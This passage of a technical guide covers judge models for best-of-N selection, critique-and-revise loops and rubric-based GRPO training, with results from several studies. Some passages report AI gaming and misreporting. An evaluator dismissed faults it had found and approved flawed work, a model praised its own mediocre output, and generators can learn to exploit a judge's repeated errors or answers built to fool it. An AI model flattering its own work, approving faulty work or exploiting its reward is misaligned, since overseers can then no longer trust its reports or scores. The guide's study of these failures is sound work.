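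| Drafts | Perfect judge | Noise equal to quality (ρ = 0.71) | Weak judge (ρ = 0.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.48 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.46 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 0.63 |

The noisy judge needs 16 drafts to do what a perfect judge could do with six. Each doubling of the number of drafts also adds less than the one before. Going from 16 drafts to 32 would double the cost and raise the essay's score by less than two points, and most developers would stop well before that.

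The money could also pay for scoring each draft several times and averaging the results. Four scores for each of 16 drafts would raise the gain from 1.25 to 1.58. Scoring 64 drafts once each takes the same number of judge calls and gains 1.66, but the generator has to write 48 more drafts. Neither approach corrects a judge's bias, such as a preference for long essays.

### Which correlation matters

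The ρ in the formula is the correlation among drafts of the same assignment, which can be much lower than the figure developers usually report. In Landesberg's test of GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, because some prompts get poor answers from every model. A judge can raise its overall correlation by giving low scores to all answers to those prompts, but this doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt.

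Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on a shared set of 500 prompts. The last column shows how much of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice each judge achieved when picking from four answers.

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same prompt | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
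| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

According to the formula, the share should equal the same-prompt correlation, and it nearly does for all five judges, even though real scores have many ties and don't follow a bell curve. So before building best-of-N, a developer can estimate its value by having people score a few drafts for each of several dozen assignments.

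Those drafts should be as similar to one another as the ones the loop will produce. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21% to 67%, though it was no better at choosing between answers of similar quality. In a pilot where every answer came from a single generator, which is how most developers use best-of-N, the overall correlation was 0.70 but the judge achieved only 2% of the possible improvement. The pilot had 24 prompts, so the 2% is rough.

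### Selection in practice

The section on verdicts describes training experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who also tested judges without any training. They used 200 medical and 200 science questions, each with its own rubric. The generators were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the judges were GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave every answer one score from 0 to 100. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the winning answer on each criterion.

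The selected answers beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and number of answers. The average gain was 7.8 points out of 100 with four answers and 17.2 points with 40. Ten times as many answers therefore gave 2.2 times the gain, close to the 2.1 times that the bell curve predicts. The average score of all the answers was about the same as that of a single answer, so the improvement came from selecting among them.

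These gains are probably larger than a developer would get on an ordinary essay, because the judge chose drafts using the same rubric that the grader used to score them. As in the training experiments, the grader was a model rather than a person.

Choosing also gets harder when the candidates are long. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges on the work of AI research agents, had them find a verified piece of work among four to seven flawed alternatives. They were less accurate than when they scored it against one alternative. Some of that drop is inevitable, since a guess is right less often with more candidates, but the drop was largest when the judges had to compare long records of how the agents had worked.

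### Choosing before the draft is finished

In beam search, the judge chooses between partial answers while the generator is still writing. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the generator writes several possible next passages, each ending at a line break. The judge estimates how likely each unfinished answer is to turn out well, and the system extends only the most promising ones. This repeats until every answer is complete, up to a limit of 30 steps, and the judge then picks a winner from the finished answers.

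The table shows the grader's scores for three budgets. "20, keep 5" means the generator wrote 20 continuations at each step and the judge kept five.

| Generator and subject | Judge | One direct answer | 4, keep 1 | 8, keep 2 | 20, keep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | GPT-OSS-20B | 36.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | GPT-OSS-20B | 55.1 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
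| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4 | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | GPT-OSS-20B | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

Larger budgets always helped, but 7 of the 24 results, including Llama's science results at every budget, were worse than letting the generator answer once. The judge has to guess how an unfinished answer will turn out, and when it keeps only one, a wrong guess can't be undone. The largest budget can also require 600 judgments of unfinished answers, compared with 20 judgments for best-of-20. Judging complete drafts seems safer for essays, where the conclusion may justify an odd opening.

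### Revising from a critique

Revision can add something that no draft contained, which selection can't. It can also damage a good draft, so a revision loop needs a way back to earlier versions:

1. The generator writes a draft, and the system saves it as the best version so far.
2. The judge checks the best version against the rubric and writes a critique that says where each fault is.
3. The generator receives the assignment, the best version and the critique. It revises the faulty passages and leaves the rest alone.
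4. The judge compares the revision with the best version. The revision takes its place only if it is clearly better.
5. The loop returns to step 2. It stops when the best version passes every criterion twice, when two rounds in a row bring no improvement, or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds. The system then returns the best version.

Zhang and colleagues tested a single round of revision on the same questions, without the comparison in step 4. To keep the rubric's wording out of the critique, they split the judge's task into two calls. In the first, the judge read the rubric and chose up to three of eight general hints, such as checking facts or covering every part of the question. In the second, it wrote the critique from those hints without seeing the rubric. The generator's revised answers scored higher than its originals in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Critiques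 from Qwen3-30B-A3B always led to larger gains than those from GPT-OSS-20B.

The judges were much larger than the generators, so some of the gain may come from their greater factual knowledge. The experiment also had no control group in which the generators revised their answers without a critique, and a second attempt might help on its own.

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*. They used separate models to write, criticise and revise, and changed the size of one at a time. The five tasks included scheduling meetings, speeding up programs and writing a missing sentence in a story. Revising with a critique from the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion parameters, gave better results on every task than revising without one. The critique raised the share of valid schedules by about 10 percentage points and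 the share of programs that were faster and still correct by 9 to 11 points.

Larger critics added little. Across six sizes of the Qwen3 model, up to 32 billion parameters, the choice of critic changed the share of valid schedules by at most 9 percentage points, while the choice of reviser changed it by 32 points. A reviser that was too small could make the draft worse. In one example, a schedule allotted only 60 minutes to a 75-minute meeting and put another meeting outside the hours when the person was free. The smallest critic identified only the short meeting, while the largest identified both faults.

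Yang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the choice of judge mattered every time, possibly because the reviser in the critic comparison was a 32-billion-parameter model. A model of that size could probably find some faults itself once a critique indicated that something was wrong. Zhang and colleagues' generators revised their own answers and were much smaller, so they depended more on the critique's content. A developer with a strong generator can reasonably try a cheap critic first.

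### Self-criticism and separate judges

A generator can also criticise its own draft. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which one model writes, comments and revises, made this loop popular. Later that year, other researchers found that models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that self-correction could even make answers worse, and that almost all the newer systems it covers base their critiques on external checks, such as running the code or looking up sources.

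Those early tests used older models and mostly problems with fixed answers. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 newer models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 found that it met them all. The models could revise their original answer up to four times. In one condition, they had to find the faults themselves. In another, they were told which items they had failed. Two models were also tested with the whole checklist, without being told which items they had failed.

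| Share of answers passing | Original answer | After own revisions | With the checklist | With the failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

Other models showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to 20.8% when it revised on its own, and to 98.4% when it received the failed checklist items. When models received only half of the checklist items as feedback, they fixed the faults in that half but still struggled with the rest. Revising without help did improve scores noticeably in a few areas, such as by 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 in law.

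The near-perfect results overstate what an ordinary critique can do, because the feedback came from the same checklist that determined the score. Many of the checklists also came from reference answers, so a failed item could reveal part of the solution. For both models in the table, about two-thirds of the improvement came from seeing the criteria, before any feedback on the answer. Much of the benefit of a separate judge may therefore come from the rubric, and a developer without a separate judge should at least show the generator the criteria.

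Besides applying a rubric, a separate judge can catch problems that the generator misses. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the generator. Giving the judge the town's accident records would remove one shared blind spot. A different model may have different blind spots, although the earlier evidence on panels suggests that models share many of them.

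For some writing tasks, the critic needs special training. *CoBG* (2026), which develops a critic for board-game rulebooks, points out that models repair errors well once someone has located them. Locating them is harder in a rulebook because the critic has to predict how the game would play. Training the critic on players' reviews helped it find faults and suggest repairs.

Self-criticism sometimes helps. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding an explicit self-critique step to a revision loop improved results in most of the mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained the most, rising from 55.6% to 58.0% on a set of 500 problems, or 12 more problems solved. This is a useful gain for one extra call, but far smaller than the gains from outside feedback in *RefineBench*.

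### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes in detail a revision loop for design and software. Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, had found that Claude praised its own work even when it was plainly mediocre, and so had one copy of Claude build and another, the evaluator, judge the result. The evaluator was also lenient at first, but making it sceptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

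The loop began with web page design. Rajasekaran wrote four criteria and gave them to both copies:

- Design quality asks whether colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- Originality asks for deliberate choices and penalises templates and typical AI patterns, such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft covers technical basics such as spacing, contrast and the hierarchy of headings.
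- Functionality asks whether visitors can understand the page and complete their tasks without guessing.

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so design quality and originality counted for more. The evaluator's prompt included a few example designs with detailed breakdowns of their scores (few-shot calibration) to bring its scores closer to the author's taste. This also made the scores drift less from round to round.

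The evaluator used Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to open the live page, click around and take screenshots. It then scored each criterion and wrote a critique, and the builder decided whether to refine the design or try a different style. Each design went through 5 to 15 rounds, which took up to four hours.

Scores generally rose and then levelled off. For a Dutch art museum's website, the ninth round produced a polished dark page, much as Rajasekaran had expected. In the tenth, the builder discarded that page and made a three-dimensional gallery with paintings on the walls and doorways between rooms. But Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, and designs tended to grow more complicated with each round.

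Even before any critique, Claude's first-round designs were noticeably better with the criteria than without them. But the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the designs look more alike, so a developer who wants variety should be careful about describing the ideal result in the rubric.

### Agreeing on what "done" means

Rajasekaran then extended the loop to building complete applications. A third copy of Claude, the planner, turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The builder worked on one feature at a time. Before writing any code, it proposed what to build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on a definition of "done". In one stage of building a program for making video games, the level editor alone had 27 criteria.

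The evaluator then used the application as a customer would and checked its database. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A score below the minimum for any of these failed the whole stage, so good visual design couldn't make up for poor functionality. The critiques were specific enough for the builder to act on. For example, the evaluator reported that a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only at the two corners where the user started and stopped dragging.

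In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then gave reasons to dismiss them and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious uses. Several times, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Even afterwards, it missed small layout problems and bugs in features that took several steps to reach.

The table compares the costs of the game maker, built with Claude Opus 4.5, and a later music program built with Opus 4.6.

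| Build | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Game maker, Claude working alone | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Game maker, full system | 6 hours | $200 |
| Music program, simplified system | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

Claude working alone produced a game maker whose games didn't respond to the controls. The full system's games worked, though one level had a wall too high to jump over.

This comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed. It includes only one run of each kind, and the system's author judged the results. The full system also had a planner, which expanded the request to 16 features, and it cost 22 times as much. For the same $200, a developer could have had Claude, working alone, build the game maker 22 times and kept the best version, but nobody tested that. The report is still useful as a detailed account of one engineer's experience building and correcting such a loop.

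### When the evaluator stops paying for itself

Opus 4.6 could work coherently for longer, so Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into stages and had the evaluator check only finished builds. The evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped with parts at the edge of the model's ability. In the music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. It was less helpful with the music itself because Claude can't hear.

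The evaluator's three checks of the music program cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. Each failed check also led to more building, and the two extra rounds cost another $42.77, bringing the feedback loop's share of the total to 43%. A developer deciding whether to keep a judge should include the cost of the revisions it causes as well as the cost of its own calls.

The answer can change with every new generator, so Rajasekaran recommends removing one component at a time and checking whether the results get worse. An earlier attempt to remove many at once made the work worse without showing which parts mattered. For the street essay, a developer could run 50 assignments with and without the revision loop and have teachers compare the results without knowing which essays went through the loop.

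### Keeping the best version

Rajasekaran's preference for middle versions suggests that a loop should save every version, but the loop still needs a way to choose among them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) tested several selection rules on converting pictures of tables into web code, a task with known answers. A program could score each version from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the correct table. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a first version and seven revisions, and judged them without seeing the correct table.

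The table shows the average change from the first version for each rule, on 476 financial tables and 272 tables from mixed documents.

| Version kept | Financial tables | Mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Chosen at random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| First with no reported errors | −0.016 | +0.006 |
| Highest score, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Highest score, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
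| Actual best | +0.019 | +0.026 |

On the financial tables, always keeping the first version beat every rule that used the judge's scores. Revising did produce better versions, as the last row shows, but the judge couldn't identify them. When two versions of a financial table differed, it gave both the same score 49% of the time. Judges from other companies chose no better on the smaller samples where Kim tried them.

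Requiring a revision to score at least 20 points higher out of 100 before it replaced the saved version helped in one of the two collections. The mixed documents improved by 0.012, or 45% of the possible gain. The financial tables did not improve, and the rule accepted changes to only 12 of the 476. Kim chose the 20-point margin after seeing the results, so it may do less well elsewhere.

The critiques themselves did not cause the average loss. On 99 financial tables, results worsened just as much when the generator received only a general request to improve the table. Rewriting a good table seems to be risky. In a separate test without critiques, Kim told the generator to keep the structure unless the picture clearly showed that it was wrong. The share of financial tables with severe losses fell from 3.6% to 0.8%, though the average didn't improve.

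Table conversion is a hard test for revision because it has one correct result and the first versions were already good. Some of the losses came from differences in convention that a human reader might not mind, such as turning a row label into a heading across the whole table. In a smaller test of six generators, those with the most room for improvement tended to gain from the loop. An essay with obvious faults should therefore benefit more than one that needs only polishing.

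These results support some simple rules for choosing a version:

- Save every version, including the first, with its scores and critique. The generator can then try something bold without putting earlier work at risk.
- Replace the best version only after a clear win, such as a preference that holds in both orders. On a tie, keep the earlier one.
- Revise the best version, even if a later one exists, so that the next round doesn't build on damage.
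- List what already works and tell the generator to preserve it. A program can check that it has kept the word limit, quotations and figures.
- Before delivery, compare the top two or three versions again, ideally with a person or a judge that didn't write the critiques.

If, on a sample that people have labelled, the judge does no better than always keeping the first draft, the developer should fix the judge before running the loop.

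### When to stop revising

Most of the gain from revision usually comes in the early rounds. In *RefineBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 received feedback on the items it had failed, and its pass rate rose from 18.7% to 81.7% after one revision and 94.3% after two. Two more revisions added only four points in total. *ModeX* (2026), which studies ways of selecting among drafts, limits its revision baseline to four rounds because the gains have typically levelled off by then. Rajasekaran's 5 to 15 rounds suit a task where the builder may start again with a new idea. For an essay, three or four rounds seems a sensible initial limit.

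The generator shouldn't decide alone when to stop revising. When the models in *RefineBench* revised without help and could choose when to stop, they usually stopped around the third or fourth turn, although most of their answers still failed. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 70% less reasoning in later turns and mostly concluded that its earlier answer was fine.

Stopping at the judge's first pass is also risky, because every round gives bad work another chance to pass by mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly passes a bad essay 20% of the time and the essay is still bad after each of five rounds. If the judge's errors are independent, the essay has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of passing at least once. Requiring two passes in the same round lowers this to 18%. The real reduction will be smaller because repeated verdicts from one judge tend to share errors. A different judge or a person is therefore a better choice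 for the second check.

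## Training a model on the judge's scores

Selection and revision improve one piece of work at a time and leave the generator unchanged, so the next essay needs another 16 drafts or several more rounds of critique. Training changes the generator so that its first drafts are better. This takes much more computation at the start, and the developer needs a model whose weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) can be changed. After training, each essay can take a single call to the generator.

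### How verdicts become learning

Most of the studies below use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. If the street essay is one of thousands of prompts, a training step works like this:

1. The generator writes several drafts for each prompt, often eight.
2. The judge checks each draft against the prompt's rubric, and a program turns the results into a reward, usually the weighted score from the section on criteria.
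3. The program compares each reward with the average for the same prompt. The result is the draft's advantage.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average drafts become more likely and those in below-average drafts become less likely.
5. The updated generator writes the drafts for the next step.

The generator never sees a model essay. It learns only which of its own drafts the judge preferred. The formula for step 3 is

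advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the judge accepts one of eight drafts, giving it a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.33. The accepted draft's advantage is therefore 0.875 ÷ 0.33 = 2.65, and each rejected draft gets −0.38. If the judge accepts six drafts, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted draft gets only 0.58. (These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight rather than seven.)

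| Drafts accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model, typically about as large as the generator, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. It also cancels out a judge's general harshness, since taking 0.2 off every draft of an essay lowers the average by 0.2 too and leaves the advantages unchanged.

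GRPO limits how far one update can go. For each token, training tries to increase

the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ) × A

where A is the draft's advantage, ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If a token in a good draft had a probability of 10%, raising it to 12% earns credit, but going beyond 12% earns nothing more. Many developers also add a penalty for drifting away from a frozen earlier copy of the generator.

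### Hard prompts

Training reinforces a rare success on a hard prompt much more strongly than one of many successes on an easy prompt. This is useful when the generator occasionally does something it should do more often. But if all eight drafts fail, they tie, and the generator learns nothing from the prompt.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often this happens. If each of G drafts passes with probability p, the chance that all of them get the same verdict is

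p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight drafts, a hard prompt with p = 0.1 has a 43% chance of being wasted. Sixteen drafts would reduce this to 19% but require twice as much computation. A very easy prompt with p = 0.9 also has a 43% chance of being wasted with eight drafts.

Partial credit makes ties rarer. Eight essays may all fail to persuade a resident who drives to work, but a rubric can reward one that answers the shopkeepers' objection. When scores still tie, *ConRub-Med* (2026), a method for medical questions, compares the answers in pairs to recover a training signal.

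A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that it magnifies small differences. If seven drafts score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the last one gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had passed and the other seven had failed. A bad draft that the judge wrongly accepts also gets this advantage if the other seven are rejected. If a judge passes 20% of bad drafts and all eight are bad, there is an 83% chance that it passes at least one, assuming independent errors. If the judge keeps making the same mistake, the generator learns to exploit it, as the next section explains. Bansal and colleagues mention a variant of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division.

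### Rubrics as Rewards

GRPO became popular for mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with the known one or run tests. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used GRPO with rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They collected about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both using reference answers. A rubric had 7.5 criteria on average, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall.

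The generator was Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards:

- A direct rating gave the judge only the question and the answer and asked for a score from 1 to 10.
- A reference rating also showed it the reference answer.
- A general rubric applied the same criteria to every question.
- An explicit rubric had the judge check question-specific criteria one by one, and a program added up the weights.
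- An implicit rubric showed the judge all the question-specific criteria and asked for one score from 1 to 10.

The implicit rubric did best overall. In relative terms, it raised scores over direct ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench (5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by doctors) and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond (a multiple-choice science test). It did only slightly better than reference ratings. The general rubric did worse because it missed what particular questions required.

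GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training and also scored the HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from the model learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on the science test is more convincing because that test has fixed answers.

A further experiment by Gunjal and colleagues helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

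| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without a judge | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Reference rating | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9% |

Compared with direct ratings, the reference alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and the two together added 12. Much of the improvement therefore comes from information about the right answer, which a developer can also supply without a rubric. The paper says even its weakest question-specific rubric "significantly surpasses" the reference rating, but the difference is 0.3 points.

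Model-written rubrics did as well as the doctors' when the model had a reference, unlike in *RubricBench*, where models had to devise criteria from the request alone. The importance labels made little difference, as a model trained without them scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for one trained with the full rubric. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

### One correct answer as a special case

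Gunjal and colleagues also show that checking an answer against a single correct one is a special case of scoring with a rubric. If the weighted score from the section on criteria has only one criterion, "matches the known answer", with a weight of 1, the reward is 1 ÷ 1 = 1 for a match and 0 ÷ 1 = 0 for anything else. A software test is another special case, with "passes the test" as the criterion.

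The training loop therefore needs no changes when a developer moves from arithmetic to essays. But the reward is only as accurate as the verdict on each criterion. A program that compares two numbers is almost never wrong, while a judge may often be wrong about whether an essay keeps the student's voice.

### Spreading a score over the answer

In ordinary GRPO, every token in a draft gets the same advantage. If the street essay scores well because its third paragraph answers the shopkeepers' objection, training also reinforces the dull opening and the invented figure in the conclusion. These errors should average out, but only over many drafts.

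Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, use the judge's internal calculations to work out which tokens earned the score. When the judge decides that a draft meets a criterion, a program calculates how sensitive that decision was to each token in the draft. This takes one backward pass, the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust weights. The program turns the results into shares that add up to 1 and divides the reward accordingly:

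token's reward = token's share × reward for the criterion

Each token's advantage then depends on the rewards from that point to the end of the draft. Suppose a four-paragraph essay earns 0.8, split 10%, 60%, 20% and 10% among its paragraphs, so they earn 0.08, 0.48, 0.16 and 0.08. The remaining reward is 0.72 at the start of the second paragraph and 0.24 at the start of the third. The third paragraph therefore gets no credit for the second's success, but the first does, since it may have contributed to it.

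The judge was a frozen copy of the untrained generator. The table shows average scores for the smallest and largest of the three generators, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the final grader.

| Generator and test | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | Grad2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HealthBench | 32.2 | 39.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ResearchQA | 41.2 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench | 45.5 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
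| Llama 3.1 8B, ResearchQA | 63.3 | 65.9 | 68.9 |

On two medical collections, ordinary GRPO took 1.7 to 1.9 times as many steps as Grad2Reward to reach the same scores. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with Qwen3-30B added only 1.4 points on HealthBench, which suggests a small model can supply much of its own feedback if someone else writes the rubric.

Scores from a second grading model, made by another company, Mistral, confirmed the gains over ordinary GRPO, so the gains don't depend on one grader's preferences. But models gave all the scores on open-ended work. On GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed answers, the trained model got 26.1%, compared with 24.7% for ordinary GRPO. Guessing among four options would get 25%, so this result is weak evidence either way.

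The method needs access to the judge's internals, which rules out most commercial judges. Chen and colleagues describe an alternative that trains a separate model to identify the tokens relevant to each criterion.

### Putting expert judgment into the reward

Experts can influence every reward in a training run by helping to write the rubric. Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, tried this with a model that rewrites users' questions to help a search engine. Their procedure had four steps:

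1. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2 and explained their grades.
2. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria: keeping the user's intent (0.35), keeping names and numbers (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15).
3. They checked that a judge using this rubric ranked rewrites as the experts did.
4. They trained the generator, Qwen3-1.7B, on a blend of the rubric score and an automatic search score.

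The blend was

reward = a × search score + (1 − a) × rubric score

The search score depended mainly on how many of the top passages contained the answer and how high they ranked. The table shows the results for a = 0.85 on 9,000 general-knowledge questions. A group of eight rewrites is "useful" if its rewards are not all equal.

| Reward | Useful groups | Answer in top three results |
|---|---|---|
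| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Found or not found | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Search score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Search score and experts' rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The graded search score gave the generator far more to learn from than a yes-or-no score, but the generator's rewrites were still no better than the users' original questions. Only adding the rubric to the reward made them better. Raising the rubric's share of the reward from 15% to 45% hardly changed the results.

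The headline improvement of 6% is over training on "found or not found", which did worse than not rewriting the questions at all. The improvement over no rewriting is a modest 2.1 percentage points. The judge can't have inflated this figure, because a program measured it by looking for the known answer in the results. Two judges that had no part in the training also rated the final answers slightly higher, at 0.755 on average compared with 0.743 without the rubric.

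In *ClinAlign* (2026), Lyu, Wang and colleagues used experts on a larger scale. GPT-5.1 drafted rubrics for 7,034 medical questions, and doctors corrected them until two agreed on each. The work took 111 doctors 632 hours and cost about $15,000, or just over $2 per question. Training on the data raised Qwen3-4B's score on the hardest part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%, again graded by a model.

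Experts don't always agree, however. Before correcting the rubrics, three doctors chose the better of two answers to each question, and they were unanimous only 55% of the time. The rubrics followed the majority, so on the other questions the generator learned a standard that one of the three doctors had rejected.

A much smaller collection of prompts may also help. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 320 prompts with expert-written criteria. Its average rubric score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its answers became a third shorter. But those 81 prompts were also used to choose which version of the model to keep, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

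### Mixing judged and checkable criteria

Bansal and colleagues blend two scores for the whole answer. Another option is to choose a scorer for each criterion. For the street essay, a program could check the accident figures against the town's records, and the judge could score the student's voice.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, RLR³, for questions about images. If a criterion has a known value, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program checks it. For other criteria, a judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1. The extracting model doesn't receive the correct value, which it might copy. Neither that model nor the judge receives the image, because a model with the image might work out the answer itself and give credit for something the generator never wrote.

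Failing one essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero. If every criterion is checkable, the method becomes ordinary training on checkable answers, which Gunjal and colleagues treat as a special case.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three public collections and averaged its scores on 15 benchmarks. The untrained model scored 73.5.

| Training collection | Final answer checked only | Mixed rubric |
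|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

Programs scored the fixed-form answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged the open-ended ones. For each run, the table shows the scores of the saved version with the best average on the same benchmarks. Choosing versions this way favours both methods, so the absolute scores are probably a little high, and differences of about one point deserve some caution.

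In a separate test, the reward system judged 95% of ordinary answers correctly with or without the program. But without the program, it wrongly gave credit to 15.1% of answers that never stated a conclusion, up from 11.5%, and to 21.2% of answers designed to fool it, up from 18.0%. Training can reinforce such errors thousands of times, so a developer should test the reward on deliberately bad answers as well as typical ones.

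*G3PO* (2026) combines checkable answers with preferences between answers. After training on medical reasoning, its model scored 48.1% on rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues' medical collection, which it had not trained on, compared with 45.4% for a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Claude Opus 5 was the judge, so these scores also depend on a model's judgment.

### What people thought of the trained models

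In some studies, experts check the reward. For *ConRub-Med*, two medical experts rated the criteria, and for *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), another medical model, doctors labelled 200 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. These checks make the reward more credible, but they don't show whether doctors would prefer the trained model's answers.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) tested that more directly for research plans. A model extracted goals and rubrics from published papers. The generator, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote eight plans for each goal, and a frozen copy of it graded them with the rubric, which the generator couldn't see. In early runs the plans kept getting longer, because more text can satisfy more criteria, so Goel and colleagues limited them to 750 words.

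Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts on each. They spent 225 hours on the work and preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. Its average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The separate questions show what had changed:

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
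| Likely to give better results | 73.4% |
| Investigates more soundly | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible | 36.4% |

The plans had become more thorough but also more complicated. The judge was supposed to consider cost and effort, and its efficiency scores rose during training. But Claude 4 Sonnet, which graded the same plans as a check, rated them less efficient as training went on.

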